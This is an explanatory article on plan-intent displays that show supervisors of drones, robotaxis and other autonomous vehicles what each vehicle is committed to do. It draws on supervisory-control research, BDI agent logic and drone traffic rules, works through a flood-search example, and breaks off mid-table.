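# Plan-intent displays: showing human supervisors what autonomous vehicles are committed to do

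## What the supervisor of autonomous vehicles does

A plan-intent display shows a person in charge of autonomous vehicles what each vehicle is going to do next. Some designs also show what the vehicle did earlier and what it would do if its current plan failed. The vehicles may be drones, driverless taxis, ships or robotic ground vehicles. The person in charge, called the supervisor or, in some of the literature, the human manager, gives a vehicle a goal rather than steering it continuously. The supervisor then monitors its progress and steps in when the work goes badly or the vehicle sends a request for help.

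### Supervisory control

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy defined it as the human work of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. In the textbook *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance*, Wickens, Hollands and colleagues (2015) credit the concept to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people might work the arms and sensors of remote submersibles and how much of that work a computer could take over. Part of the textbook's definition is that the person no longer operates the physical machinery directly.

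Supervising an autonomous vehicle differs from piloting mostly in pace. A pilot with a joystick corrects the aircraft's drift many times a minute, while a supervisor acts less often. The supervisor sets a goal, which is a state of affairs to bring about. The vehicle computes a plan, an ordered set of steps that would reach the goal, and carries it out, making the small corrections itself. The supervisor monitors what happens and changes the goal or the plan if events differ from what he or she wanted.

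Sheridan's short essay *Automation* divided the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. "Programming" here means giving the computer its instructions, which for a drone may be no more than drawing a box on a map. Sheridan compared studying this role to studying management, and doubted that any single model would cover it. Monitoring matters most for display design, because the supervisor must already know a machine's plan to notice that the machine has departed from it.

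### Who holds the role now

The best-documented supervisors are the remote assistants of driverless taxi and truck companies. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey sent questions about them to seven US companies, and all seven replied. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) likens the truck company's remote specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. It says the specialist supplies information, and the truck's software acts on it only if it can find a safe way to do so. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026), from the company that runs the largest US robotaxi service, rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because a dispatcher monitors a flight for the whole journey, whereas Waymo's agents monitor no vehicle continuously. They answer a request, usually within seconds, and return to a pool.

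The companies agree that the driving software keeps control, with one partial exception. Tesla told Markey that its operators may drive a car directly as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour. Five of the others described both what their staff may do and what the vehicle does if the connection fails or nobody answers, as their letters to Markey set out:

| Company | What remote staff may do | What the vehicle does without them |
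|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's proposed plan or suggest another path | Moves to or keeps a safe position and stops |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Comes to a safe state |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths round obstacles | Drives on until it finds a place to pull over |
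| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | Can pull over automatically |

Zoox said its tool shows staff what the software senses and the actions it intends to take, so a modest plan-intent display is already in commercial use. The work also changes as the software improves. Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 helped a car past an unusual stationary obstacle, compared with about 6% by early 2026. These are shares of all its remote interactions and don't show how often staff step in. All seven companies declined to disclose that frequency, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report Senator Edward J. Markey's office released after the companies replied.

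It is hard to establish how many vehicles one person oversees. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000. An even split would give each agent about 43 vehicles, but Waymo doesn't assign agents to specific cars, and it withheld its actual operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential. Rides may be a better measure of how thinly human attention is spread, and the company reported over 400,000 a week, or about 34 for every hour that an agent is on duty. By December 2026 the fleet had grown to 4,000 vehicles in 15 US cities, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. Chinese regulators long required a far more cautious ratio of roughly one remote operator for every three robotaxis and have since loosened the rule, if the secondary account in Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has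 approximately 70 remote assistance agents* is right.

A Waymo agent performs only some of Sheridan's six supervisory functions. The agent diagnoses and intervenes but does not monitor. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent supplied incorrect information. According to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, the car's software had sent the agent the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The question did not include what the car would do after a yes or a no.

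The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey sees the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their software ignores dangerous advice. One incident cannot show how often the software does so. But the doubt is reasonable, because software that sends a question when it cannot classify what is in front of it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

Drone supervisors come closer to the full role because they plan and monitor missions as well as answer requests. In the United States, their numbers depend on a pending regulation, Part 108, which would permit routine flights beyond the operator's line of sight. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) names emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics as the fields it could transform. The Federal Aviation Administration proposed the rule in August 2025 and had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version, which was still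 under review days before the deadline, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

At sea, operators in shore control centres watch over ships that carry a small crew or none. On land, armies are working on having a crew in one armoured vehicle direct several robotic ones. US Army researchers have developed displays for this with simulated robotic combat vehicles.

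### Three drones over a flooded valley

In an invented example, a river has flooded a valley, and one supervisor oversees three drones, A, B and C, from a desk outside the flood zone. Drone B is searching sector 2 on the map. Its plan is to finish that sector, inspect a bridge at 14:20 and then fly home. It can inspect the bridge from the east or west bank.

Two standing rules can end this plan early. If B's battery falls to 30%, B flies straight home, even if it hasn't finished its tasks. If B has had no radio link for 60 seconds, it lands on a school field.

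An ordinary map display would show the supervisor B's current position, heading, speed and battery charge. The bridge appointment, the choice of bank and the two standing rules would be only in B's software and perhaps in the supervisor's memory of the morning briefing. The supervisor also has to remember drones A and C.

### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-level scale, which human-factors researchers still use, to describe how control passes from person to machine. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it narrows them down, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ in whether the person hears about it afterwards.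 At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person.

A single vehicle rarely operates at the same level for every decision. Drone B's return at 30% battery belongs near the top of the scale, because B turns for home without human approval. The choice between the east and west banks could be at level 5, with B proposing one and waiting for an answer. Robotaxis also mix levels. The software brakes and steers with no human involved, but the car may stop and wait for advice about a blocked street.

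The scale is limited as a guide to display design because it describes who has authority over a choice but not what the choice will be. A supervisor who knows that B's battery rule works at level 7 knows that B will act before reporting, but has to find out from another source where B will go and which task it will abandon on the way.

### Situation awareness

Researchers who study pilots, air traffic controllers and other operators use the term situation awareness for a person's grasp of what is going on. The usual account, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next.

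In the valley, the supervisor perceives that B's battery is at 38% and that B is still in sector 2. Understanding means realizing that the battery is draining faster than the search is progressing. Projection means concluding that B will reach 30% before 14:20 and that nobody will inspect the bridge.

A good battery gauge serves the first level well. The third level is harder. A supervisor can project the rise of the water from its past rise, or the path of a drifting boat from the current, but the same method fails for an autonomous vehicle that follows a plan. Drone B may be flying steadily north on the last leg of a search pattern and be due to turn round in twenty seconds, and the supervisor cannot tell this from its heading. To project B's position at 14:20, the supervisor needs to know B's plan and the conditions under which B would abandon it.

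The supervisor also needs the projection early. Waymo reports that its agents respond to a car's request within seconds on average, but they are trained staff answering a specific question. A supervisor who must notice a problem unprompted, among several vehicles, will probably take longer.

### Automation surprise

When projection fails, the result is often an automation surprise, in which the machine does something its operator did not expect. The term comes from the airline cockpit. In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied pilots of highly automated airliners and found that even experienced crews sometimes could not explain what the automation was doing or predict what it would do next. Often the equipment was working, but the autopilot had changed modes, or control states, and the crew had missed the change or had not known it was possible.

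Drone B can produce such a surprise even when it is working correctly. Suppose that at 14:05 its battery reaches 30%, so B leaves sector 2 and flies away from the bridge. A supervisor who has forgotten the battery rule could think from the map that B has finished early, that its navigation has failed, or that a colleague has sent it somewhere else. While the supervisor checks these explanations, nobody is watching A and C. The supervisor may even order B back to the bridge, overriding a rule that was protecting the aircraft.

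Losing the link is worse. After 60 seconds B descends towards the school field, and the supervisor can neither query nor redirect it. The supervisor knows only what he or she learned about the landing before the link was lost. The robotaxi companies' pull-over manoeuvres raise the same problem, though a car stopped at the roadside is easier to find than a drone in a flood.

Training and simpler rules help with surprises of this kind, and so does showing the supervisor in advance what the machine will do next. Sheridan listed "explication of intention" among the things that trust in a machine requires, along with reliability, robustness and familiarity. A vehicle's intention is a plan or goal that it has adopted and will keep pursuing until a stated condition ends it. Drone B's bridge inspection, for example, would end if its battery reading fell to 30%.

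## Intention as a committed plan

Four other notions are easy to confuse with a machine's intention.

| Notion | In the flooded valley | How it differs from an intention |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | Photographing a dam upstream would be worth something | B may never act on it, and it may clash with other desires |
| Goal | Somebody has images of the bridge | It leaves the means open, and B may not have started to pursue it |
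| Forecast | B's charge will reach 30% before 14:20 | B expects this but isn't trying to bring it about |
| Operator intent | The supervisor wants to know whether ambulances can cross | It belongs to the supervisor, and B can complete its plan without satisfying it |

A vehicle's intention can differ from a forecast of what it will do. When B's charge is at 38% and falling too fast, B still intends to inspect the bridge at 14:20, but a good forecast is that it won't. The supervisor could not tell what B was trying to do if the map showed only the forecast, and would expect an inspection that never happens if it showed only the plan.

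Operator intent can also stop matching the machine's intention. *When does a Human Replan?* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2018) assumes that the person holds the intent and the robot executes it. The robot crosses a map marked with enemy positions. The operator tells it how to travel by mixing three adverbs (quickly, stealthily and efficiently) on a colour palette, and the robot follows a path that fits the mixture. If the enemies move, the robot may keep following its path towards the right destination even though the path is no longer stealthy. The robot's intention then no longer matches the operator's intent, although neither has changed.

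### Bratman's partial plans

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman gave the standard account of what an intention adds to a desire. He argued that intentions have a role of their own, whereas many philosophers had tried to explain them as combinations of beliefs and desires. A woman can spend all afternoon wanting both to go to a concert and to stay at home. Once she intends to go, she stops weighing the two options, works out how to get there and turns down an invitation to dinner.

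Bratman took intentions to be partial plans. B's plan fixes the inspection at 14:20 but leaves open which bank to use, so B's planner has to settle that in time to fly there. In Bratman's terms, the intention prompts reasoning about means. It also excludes incompatible options. If the supervisor asks at 14:10 for pictures of a dam twenty minutes away, B cannot do both, and its planner should refuse or refer the request. Photographing a road on the way to the bridge causes no conflict. Finally, the intention resists reconsideration. A slight change in the wind may alter B's speed, but it doesn't make the planner reconsider whether to inspect the bridge.

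People need this resistance partly because they have limited time to think. That reason is weaker for a drone, since Shaikh and Goodrich's planner could already produce a new path in under two seconds. Bratman's other reason, coordination, applies to machines as much as to people. The supervisor has sent A and C elsewhere because B is due at the bridge, and if B kept reconsidering whether to go there, nobody could plan around it.

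Bratman also held that people don't intend every consequence they foresee. A patient who has a tooth filled expects pain but doesn't intend it. B's flight to the bridge leaves sector 3 without a drone, and B's planner may well have predicted this. But B is not trying to leave sector 3 empty, and it would do nothing to keep the sector empty if another drone arrived. A list of B's intentions will therefore omit some effects of its plan that the supervisor cares about.

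### Persistent goals

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque put part of Bratman's account into logic. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), specify how an agent is committed to a goal by stating when the agent may drop it. An agent here is anything that acts on information about its surroundings, such as B's control software. Their basic notion is the persistent goal:

P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p) )

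Let x be drone B and let p be the statement that B has inspected the bridge. The formula has three parts. B has the goal that p will become true later. B believes that p is not true yet. And before B drops the goal, it must come to believe either that p is true or that p will never be true, written □¬p ("always not p").

An agent keeps or drops a goal based on what it believes. A drone that wrongly records a bridge inspection as complete will drop the goal, and a drone that hasn't received news of the bridge's collapse will keep it.

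The 1994 survey entry *Cohen and Levesque* explains how an intention to act builds on a persistent goal. An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having believed it was about to do the action and then done it. The belief requirement rules out accidents. If B's camera happens to sweep across the bridge while B is searching sector 2, B has pictures of the bridge but has not carried out an intention to inspect it.

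The same entry lists seven properties that Cohen and Levesque, following Bratman, expected of intentions. One is that agents do not believe they will fail to achieve what they intend. A simple drone can easily violate this. Its battery software may predict 30% charge by 14:05 while its mission software still holds the 14:20 appointment. No part of the program compares the two, so the supervisor has to notice the contradiction.

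### Belief-desire-intention agents

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are programs built on this model. Each one stores beliefs (its data about the world, which may be wrong), desires (objectives it could pursue, which may conflict) and intentions (the courses of action it has selected).

The reason to store intentions separately is an engineering one. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe a system that works out the landing order at an airport while the wind keeps changing. If the system recalculates after every change, it uses up time it could spend directing aircraft, and the wind may change again before it finishes. If it never recalculates, it may carry out a plan that no longer works. They propose storing the latest choice and reconsidering it only after a significant change.

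This assumes that the software can recognize a significant change at once. The assumption is reasonable at an airport with radar but much less so over a flood, where a bridge may collapse a kilometre away without B's sensors detecting it.

Rao and Georgeff's idealized program runs in a repeating cycle. It reads new events from a queue, lists the options they create, selects some, and adds these to its intentions. It then performs the next action in an intention and collects any events that have occurred meanwhile. Finally, it drops intentions that it has achieved or that have become impossible. In drone B, the supervisor's request for an inspection would enter the queue as an event. The inspection would then remain among B's intentions through thousands of cycles, until B had completed it or could no longer do so.

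A system called OASIS, which was being tested on live radar data at Sydney airport in 1995, applied the idea. Its scheduling agent fixed a landing sequence and kept to it until every aircraft had landed in that order, or until the agent no longer believed that the next aircraft could meet its assigned time. If the wind shifted but all the aircraft could still arrive on time, the agent kept the sequence. Rao and Georgeff point out that classical decision theory would have required a new calculation. The fixed sequence might be slightly less efficient than a new one, but a person reading it could expect it to hold for the next few minutes.

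### Three commitment rules

The OASIS scheduler follows one of three commitment rules that Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, had defined four years earlier. They represent the future as a tree, with a branch for each course of events open to the agent. An outcome is inevitable if it occurs on every branch, and optional if it occurs on at least one. All three rules have the same form:

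INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U E )

The sign ◇ means "eventually", U means "until", and φ is what the agent intends, here that B has inspected the bridge. Under each rule, an agent that intends φ keeps that intention until condition E holds, and the rules differ only in E.

| Commitment rule | Condition E | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ) | The agent believes it has succeeded |
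| Single-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) | It believes it has succeeded, or it no longer believes that success is possible |
| Open-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) | It believes it has succeeded, or success is no longer one of its goals |

Suppose B has finished its search and has plenty of charge and a good radio link. The supervisor's screen shows "Inspect bridge 14:20, then fly home". At 14:08 the police close the bridge permanently. The supervisor no longer needs the pictures and deletes the inspection from B's goals. At 14:12 the bridge collapses, and a report of the collapse reaches B's software.

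If B is blindly committed, it flies to the bridge anyway. Rao and Georgeff's 1995 paper describes a blindly committed agent as one that rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments, so neither the supervisor's deletion nor the report has any effect. B reaches the wreckage at 14:20 and circles there until its battery falls to 30%. It leaves only because a separate standing rule sends it home at that level.

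A single-minded B also carries on after 14:08. The bridge is still standing, so the inspection is still possible, and a change of goals doesn't make B drop its intention. It turns for home at 14:12, when it receives the report. An open-minded B turns for home at 14:08.

Until 14:08 the screen would look the same in all three cases. A supervisor who knew only the displayed plan could not tell whether B would turn back at 14:08, at 14:12 or when its battery ran low.

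If the police had not closed the bridge, the single-minded and open-minded drones would have behaved alike. Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe that its goals are achievable, so after the report of the collapse, either drone would have stopped believing it could reach the goal and dropped it. The two rules give different results only when people change their minds about something the vehicle can still do, which happens often in supervised work.

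The timing also depends on what information B has received. If nobody relays the report, a single-minded B behaves like a blind one until its own camera shows the gap. A supervisor who learned of the collapse by radio may assume that B has the report too and be surprised when it keeps going. To predict B's behaviour, the supervisor needs to know both its commitment rule and the relevant part of its data.

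Rao and Georgeff's logic also assumes that no agent keeps an intention forever. Combined with the blind rule, this implies that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. If the bridge no longer exists, B can satisfy both requirements only by recording an inspection that it never made. Rao and Georgeff rule this out for "competent" agents, which they define as agents whose beliefs are true, but they acknowledge that real agents often cannot meet that standard.

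Rao and Georgeff don't recommend one rule for every purpose, and in 1995 they left the choice to the user. For a supervised vehicle the open-minded rule looks best, because under the other two the intention persists even if the supervisor changes the goal. But a mistaken click or a corrupted message can also change the goals and turn B round. A mixed rule, which Rao and Georgeff describe as particularly interesting, is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Under it, B would abandon the inspection if the supervisor withdrew it, but once B had chosen the east bank, it would not reopen that choice for a slightly better view from the west.

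None of the three rules covers what happens if the vehicle gives up by mistake, for example because the collapse report was about a different bridge upstream. *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* extends a framework in which an agent adopts a goal at somebody's request and keeps it unless that person cancels the request. In the extended version, the agent also drops a goal it believes is impossible, and may adopt it again if it learns that this belief was wrong. B could therefore turn back towards the bridge ten minutes into its flight home. A supervisor who had watched the inspection disappear from the screen would have no warning.

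### Dormant intentions

Rao and Georgeff's rules mostly describe a whole agent, but a drone may need to be stubborn about one task and flexible about another. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, attaches the conditions to each intention separately. The paper, published in September 2026, is a theoretical work about AI assistants and reports no experiments. It defines an intention as a structure with five parts:

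i = (g, p, κ, τ, 𝓑)

The target, g, is what the intention should bring about or preserve, and p is its priority. The persistence condition, κ, specifies when the intention should remain in force, and the termination condition, τ, when it ends. The last part, 𝓑, is the set of behaviours permitted in carrying out the intention.

For the bridge inspection, g would be a set of usable pictures, with a lower priority than getting home safely. The inspection would remain in force while B had more than 30% charge and a working link, and would end when the pictures were complete or the supervisor cancelled it. The permitted behaviours might include approaching from either bank but not flying under the bridge.

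Ferreira also distinguishes between dormant, pressing and active intentions. An intention is dormant when it is one of the agent's standing commitments but nothing in the situation calls for it. It becomes pressing when the situation calls for it and the agent has not yet begun to act on it. It is active while the agent is acting on it. For example, B's commitment to fly home when its battery is low is dormant at 70% charge. At 30% it becomes pressing and, almost at once, active.

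Dormant intentions are easy to confuse with fallbacks. B's fallback for a lost link is a plan to descend and land on the school field. The dormant intention is B's standing commitment to carry out that plan once the link has been down for 60 seconds. An interface that showed only active intentions would leave out both of B's standing rules.

An intention also needs a label showing how it ended. In the original version of CAN, a programming language for BDI agents, the agent removed an intention from its store whether the task succeeded or failed, so a person reading the store could not tell which had happened. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) labels each task as pending, active, success or failure.

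In one example, a drone collects an object by one of three routes. Its goal succeeds if it reaches the destination and fails if a sensor or the engine develops a fault. After a sensor fault, the drone returns to base. After an engine fault, it lands and sends its position to a human teammate, who can fetch it. The program therefore specifies which conditions end the intention and what the drone does next.

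Archibald and colleagues also estimate a task's progress as the share of steps completed in the current plan. This figure can fall, as in their worked example, where a task is at 75% when an action fails and the agent switches to a longer plan on which it has completed only 40% of the steps. They used automated verification to check that the labels and estimates were correct in their model, but did not test whether people found them useful.

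### Operational intent in drone traffic

Drone operators already declare one kind of intention to each other. Companies flying in the same area need to know where each other's drones will be, so their traffic-management services exchange a record called an operational intent. The standards body ASTM International defined the format in 2021, in F3548-21. An operational intent consists of one or more blocks of airspace, each with the times the drone will enter and leave. B's operational intent for the afternoon might consist of a block over sector 2, a corridor along the river, a block around the bridge from 14:18 to 14:35, and a corridor home.

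The standard gives an operational intent four states. It is accepted before the flight, once the operator's service has checked it for conflicts and shared it, and activated while the drone is flying under it. It becomes nonconforming if the drone strays outside its declared blocks, and contingent if the drone can't return to them, as might happen if B lost its link and headed for the school field. In these last two states, the service publishes additional blocks to show where the drone may be.

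The accepted and activated states resemble Ferreira's dormant and active intentions. The conflict check resembles Bratman's exclusion of incompatible options, except that it applies between companies. Once B's block round the bridge is in the system, another operator whose flight has the same priority must plan around it.

A supervisor learns much less from an operational intent than they would from B's own plan. The block around the bridge doesn't show whether B will inspect the structure or drop supplies beside it, or what B will do if the bridge falls. The operator also declares the blocks for B. If B's software holds a different plan, the declaration is wrong, and other operators may not find out until B leaves its blocks.

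Since January 2023, the EU's Implementing Regulation 2021/664 has required a similar declaration in areas that a member state designates as "U-space" airspace. An operator there needs a flight authorization, asks the service provider to activate it when the drone is ready to leave, and must request a new one if the drone cannot stay within the permitted deviations. The operator must also make its contingency procedures available to the provider, so the rules cover part of what the drone will do if its plan fails.

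In July 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration allowed two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to fly in the same airspace near Dallas without people on the ground watching the aircraft. Traffic-management services keep the two fleets apart. The proposed Part 108 rule would require operators to coordinate their planned flights through such services, and a companion rule, Part 146, would regulate the companies that provide them.

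### The objection that machine intention is only a metaphor

The philosopher John Searle would have denied that B intends anything. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he noted that people often speak of cars and adding machines as if they understood things, and say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell. He regarded such talk as metaphor and thought it proved nothing about the machine. On this view, a display of B's intentions would describe B only metaphorically.

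In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett gave a well-known account of when a system has beliefs and desires. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. People do this when they play against a chess computer, usually without knowing anything about its program. For Dennett, if this method reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact about whether it has them.

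Even if Dennett is right, relying on the stance to supervise a drone is unsafe, because it leads the supervisor to predict what a rational vehicle would do, while the actual vehicle may have crude rules and out-of-date information. If B's charge reaches 30% in the middle of its search, its battery rule sends it home at once, but a supervisor who asks what a sensible searcher would do might expect it to finish the last strip first.

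Rao and Georgeff's 1995 account supports a more useful reply to Searle. In it, an intention is the part of a system's state that holds the currently chosen course of action. Whether B has such a part is a factual question about its software, which an engineer can test by finding the record, changing 14:20 to 14:40 and seeing whether B arrives twenty minutes later. If the record also stays in place after minor news, blocks conflicting tasks and is deleted under a known condition, it has the functions that Bratman ascribed to intentions. B need not be conscious or understand what a bridge is. Searle could accept all this and still say that B has no intentions in the human sense, but that would not make the display less accurate.

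The reply works only if the software contains the record. Rao and Georgeff recommend storing beliefs, desires and intentions separately, partly because this helps when a system has to communicate with humans. They also say that a program can fit the BDI description without having data structures for beliefs, desires and intentions. If a vehicle runs such a program, or has learned its behaviour from examples, the display may show an intention inferred from how the vehicle acts.

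Searle's objection does identify a practical danger in the word "intends". A human colleague who intends to inspect a bridge will turn back if she finds the bridge gone, even if nobody has given her a rule for that case. A supervisor who reads "intends to inspect bridge" on a screen may expect the same judgment from B. "Inspect bridge until pictures complete or battery at 30%" is clumsier, but it shows the supervisor that B will not turn back just because the bridge is gone.

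## How decisions and triggers differ from intentions

A decision is an event in which a person or program chooses among options. An intention is the lasting state that the choice produces. A trigger is an event or condition that starts a step, activates a waiting plan or prompts somebody to reconsider. Drone B's supervisor decided on the bridge inspection at the 09:30 briefing, which took perhaps a minute. The intention to inspect the bridge has been in B's software ever since. At 14:06 the clock triggers B's departure from sector 2.

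Engineers sometimes use "intent" and "decision" interchangeably. *Autonomous vehicle control system* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2018), a patent assigned to Northrop Grumman, describes software for an unmanned vehicle that can choose among stored plans such as nominal, expedite, caution and stop, or ask a person for instructions. The software scores each plan on weighted factors such as performance and the consequences of a collision, selects one, and issues what the patent calls an "intent decision". Selecting a plan is a decision. Whether the vehicle then has an intention depends on how long it keeps the plan before scoring the options again, which the patent's claims do not specify. A supervisor who saw "caution" on a screen could not tell whether the vehicle would keep that plan for ten minutes or half a second.

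### Plan rules in an agent program

Belief-desire-intention programs handle decisions, triggers and intentions in different places. The programmer writes plan rules of this form:

event : context ← steps

The event in a rule is the trigger. The context is a condition the agent checks against its beliefs when the event occurs, and the steps are what the agent will do if the condition holds. Archibald and colleagues write their drone's rules this way. SPADE-BDI's *The AgentSpeak language*, a guide to programming such agents, uses the same form, with a plus or minus sign to show whether the event is the addition or deletion of a belief or goal.

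B's two standing rules could look like this:

battery_low : airborne ← drop_tasks; fly_home; land

link_lost : airborne ← drop_tasks; fly_to_school; land

The first event occurs at 30% charge and the second after 60 seconds without a link.

In AgentSpeak, the language Rao introduced in *AgentSpeak(L)* (1996), an agent makes these decisions through three selection functions. One picks an event from the queue, another picks a plan whose rules fit the event and the context, and the third picks which of the agent's intentions to advance next. The agent's designer supplies all three.

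At 13:30 B's charge is 70%, and both rules are unused in its plan library, which is separate from its intentions. At 14:05 the charge reaches 30%. B's beliefs change, and battery_low joins the queue, perhaps behind a new wind report. The event function picks battery_low. The program finds one rule for that event and checks that B is in the air. If B were on its charging pad, the check would fail and B would stay there. Only one plan applies, so the plan function has no choice to make, and the person who wrote the rule decided what B would do, possibly weeks ago.

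According to the survey *BDI Agent Architectures*, a plan that responds to an external event forms the root of a new intention. B now has two intentions, an old one to inspect the bridge and a new one to fly home. The intention function selects the new one, whose drop_tasks step deletes the inspection. Without that step, B would keep both intentions and might head for home in one cycle and for the bridge in the next.

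Suppose the battery reading then recovers to 31%, which can happen when the motors draw less power. The condition that triggered the return is no longer true, but B keeps flying home because the event has already created the intention and nothing in the rule cancels it. A supervisor who knew only the 30% threshold might expect B to go back to the bridge.

If the radio link fails at 14:07, while B is on its way home, link_lost occurs a minute later and B diverts to the school field. The programmer could prevent this by changing the context of the link_lost rule to "airborne and not already going home". Both versions fit the two rules the supervisor learned at the briefing, so even a supervisor who remembered the briefing perfectly could not predict where B would land. Similarly, in the drone program by Archibald and colleagues, the rules for returning to base and for landing both apply if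 a sensor and the engine fail together, and the rules themselves do not determine which takes priority.

Other decisions alter an existing intention. B's plan for the inspection includes the step "reach a bank", which raises an event inside the program. Two rules match the event, one for each bank, and the plan function picks the one for the east bank. The program adds this plan to the top of the inspection intention instead of starting a new intention, so the intention is a stack of plans. At 14:16 the stack might have "inspect the bridge" at the bottom, "reach the east bank" above it and "fly to the weir" on top. The top entry changes every minute or two, while the bottom one lasts until the inspection ends. A supervisor who saw only the top entry would see a series of small movements with no apparent purpose.

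The stack doesn't record which event started it. In the original CAN language, agents also deleted each event as soon as they adopted a plan to handle it. The version by Archibald and colleagues keeps the event and links it to the intention with an identifier, so a screen could show that vehicle B is flying home because its charge reached 30% at 14:05.

Archibald and colleagues also give the agent a separate list that pairs beliefs with events. When a belief on the list becomes true, the agent adopts the event or events paired with it. In their drone, the belief that it has parked triggers the call to its human teammate.

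### Triggers that ask a person to reconsider

Shaikh and Goodrich use "trigger" more narrowly, for an event that signals to a person that it is time to reconsider the robot's current path and compare it with a new one. Under B's battery rule, a trigger leads to a new intention without involving anyone. In Shaikh and Goodrich's design, the robot proposes a new path and the person decides whether to switch to it. They describe four triggers.

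The simplest trigger is a timer. At a fixed interval, the robot presents its current path and a newly computed one, whether or not anything has changed. The length of the interval is not specified. A short interval would interrupt the person with paths that barely differ, and a long one would let the robot follow an outdated path for longer.

The change-in-intent trigger occurs when the path has drifted from what the operator asked for. The operator's mixture of quickly, stealthily and efficiently becomes three weights that add up to 1. Each path has a cost on each of the three objectives, which the software rescales against the paths it offered at the start:

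oᵢ = (Jᵢ − min Jᵢ) / (max Jᵢ − min Jᵢ)

Here Jᵢ is the path's raw cost on objective i, and oᵢ is 0 for the cheapest of the original paths and 1 for the dearest. An objective with a high weight should have a low cost, so the software subtracts each weight from 1.01 to get a vector h′ that can be compared with the costs. (Subtracting from 1 would turn a weight of 1 into zero and remove that objective from the comparison.) It then computes the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction:

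similarity = (h′ · o) / (|h′| |o|)

Suppose an operator cares only about stealth. The weights are (0, 1, 0) and h′ is (1.01, 0.01, 1.01). The chosen path is slow and burns a lot of fuel but stays well hidden. Its costs are (0.8, 0.05, 0.7), and their similarity to h′ is 0.997. Then an enemy moves close to the path, and the stealth cost rises to 0.9. The path hasn't changed, but the similarity falls to 0.77, so the robot prompts the operator.

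Shaikh and Goodrich set the threshold at the original path's similarity, so, taken literally, any fall in similarity would count as drift. This measure also compares only the proportions between the costs. If all three rescaled costs doubled, the similarity would stay the same, and the supervisor would get no prompt even though the path had become worse in every respect.

Under the homotopy trigger, the robot prompts the person when its new path belongs to a different homotopy class from the current one, even if both match the operator's weights equally well. Two paths are in the same class if one can be bent into the other without crossing an obstacle, so a path that passes to the left of a wood is in a different class from one that passes to the right. The prompt is useful because the person may know something about one side of the wood that the cost figures omit.

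The user-initiated trigger lets the person pause the robot at any time and put it on the new path. It doesn't fit Shaikh and Goodrich's own definition well, because a person who presses the button has already begun to reconsider and doesn't need a signal to do so.

Shaikh and Goodrich planned to require a timed prompt between any two drift or homotopy prompts, to avoid annoying people. If an enemy moved twice in quick succession, the operator would learn of the second move only at the next timed prompt. After any prompt, the operator still has to compare the old and new paths, because it is possible that only the new one matches their intent, that both do, or that neither does.

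Shaikh and Goodrich give no experimental results. They write that their simulations "show promise" but give no figures. They also say they planned a study of which triggers people considered useful.

### Four hard cases

In many situations, a decision, a trigger and an intention occur together, so it makes little difference which one a screen shows. At four moments in B's day, they do not all occur together.

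At 13:30, with the charge at 70%, the battery rule is armed. Its trigger is set, but no plan to fly home is active.

At 14:00 the intention to inspect the bridge is four and a half hours old. A new supervisor took over at 13:00 and was not at the briefing.

At 14:10 B is on its way to the bridge when a rescue helicopter enters the valley. B's planner changes the route to pass west of a hill instead of east. B still intends to inspect the bridge at 14:20.

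In the last case, on another afternoon, the supervisor approves the west bank at 14:00. At 14:03 a ground crew reports a fallen power line there, and the supervisor switches to the east bank. B has not yet left sector 2, so it never acts on the earlier decision.

The table lists the mistake a supervisor is likely to make when shown only the decision, only the trigger or only the intention. Here, "intention" means the active intention without its detailed route.

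| Case | Shown only the decision | Shown only the trigger | Shown only the intention |
|---|---|---|---|
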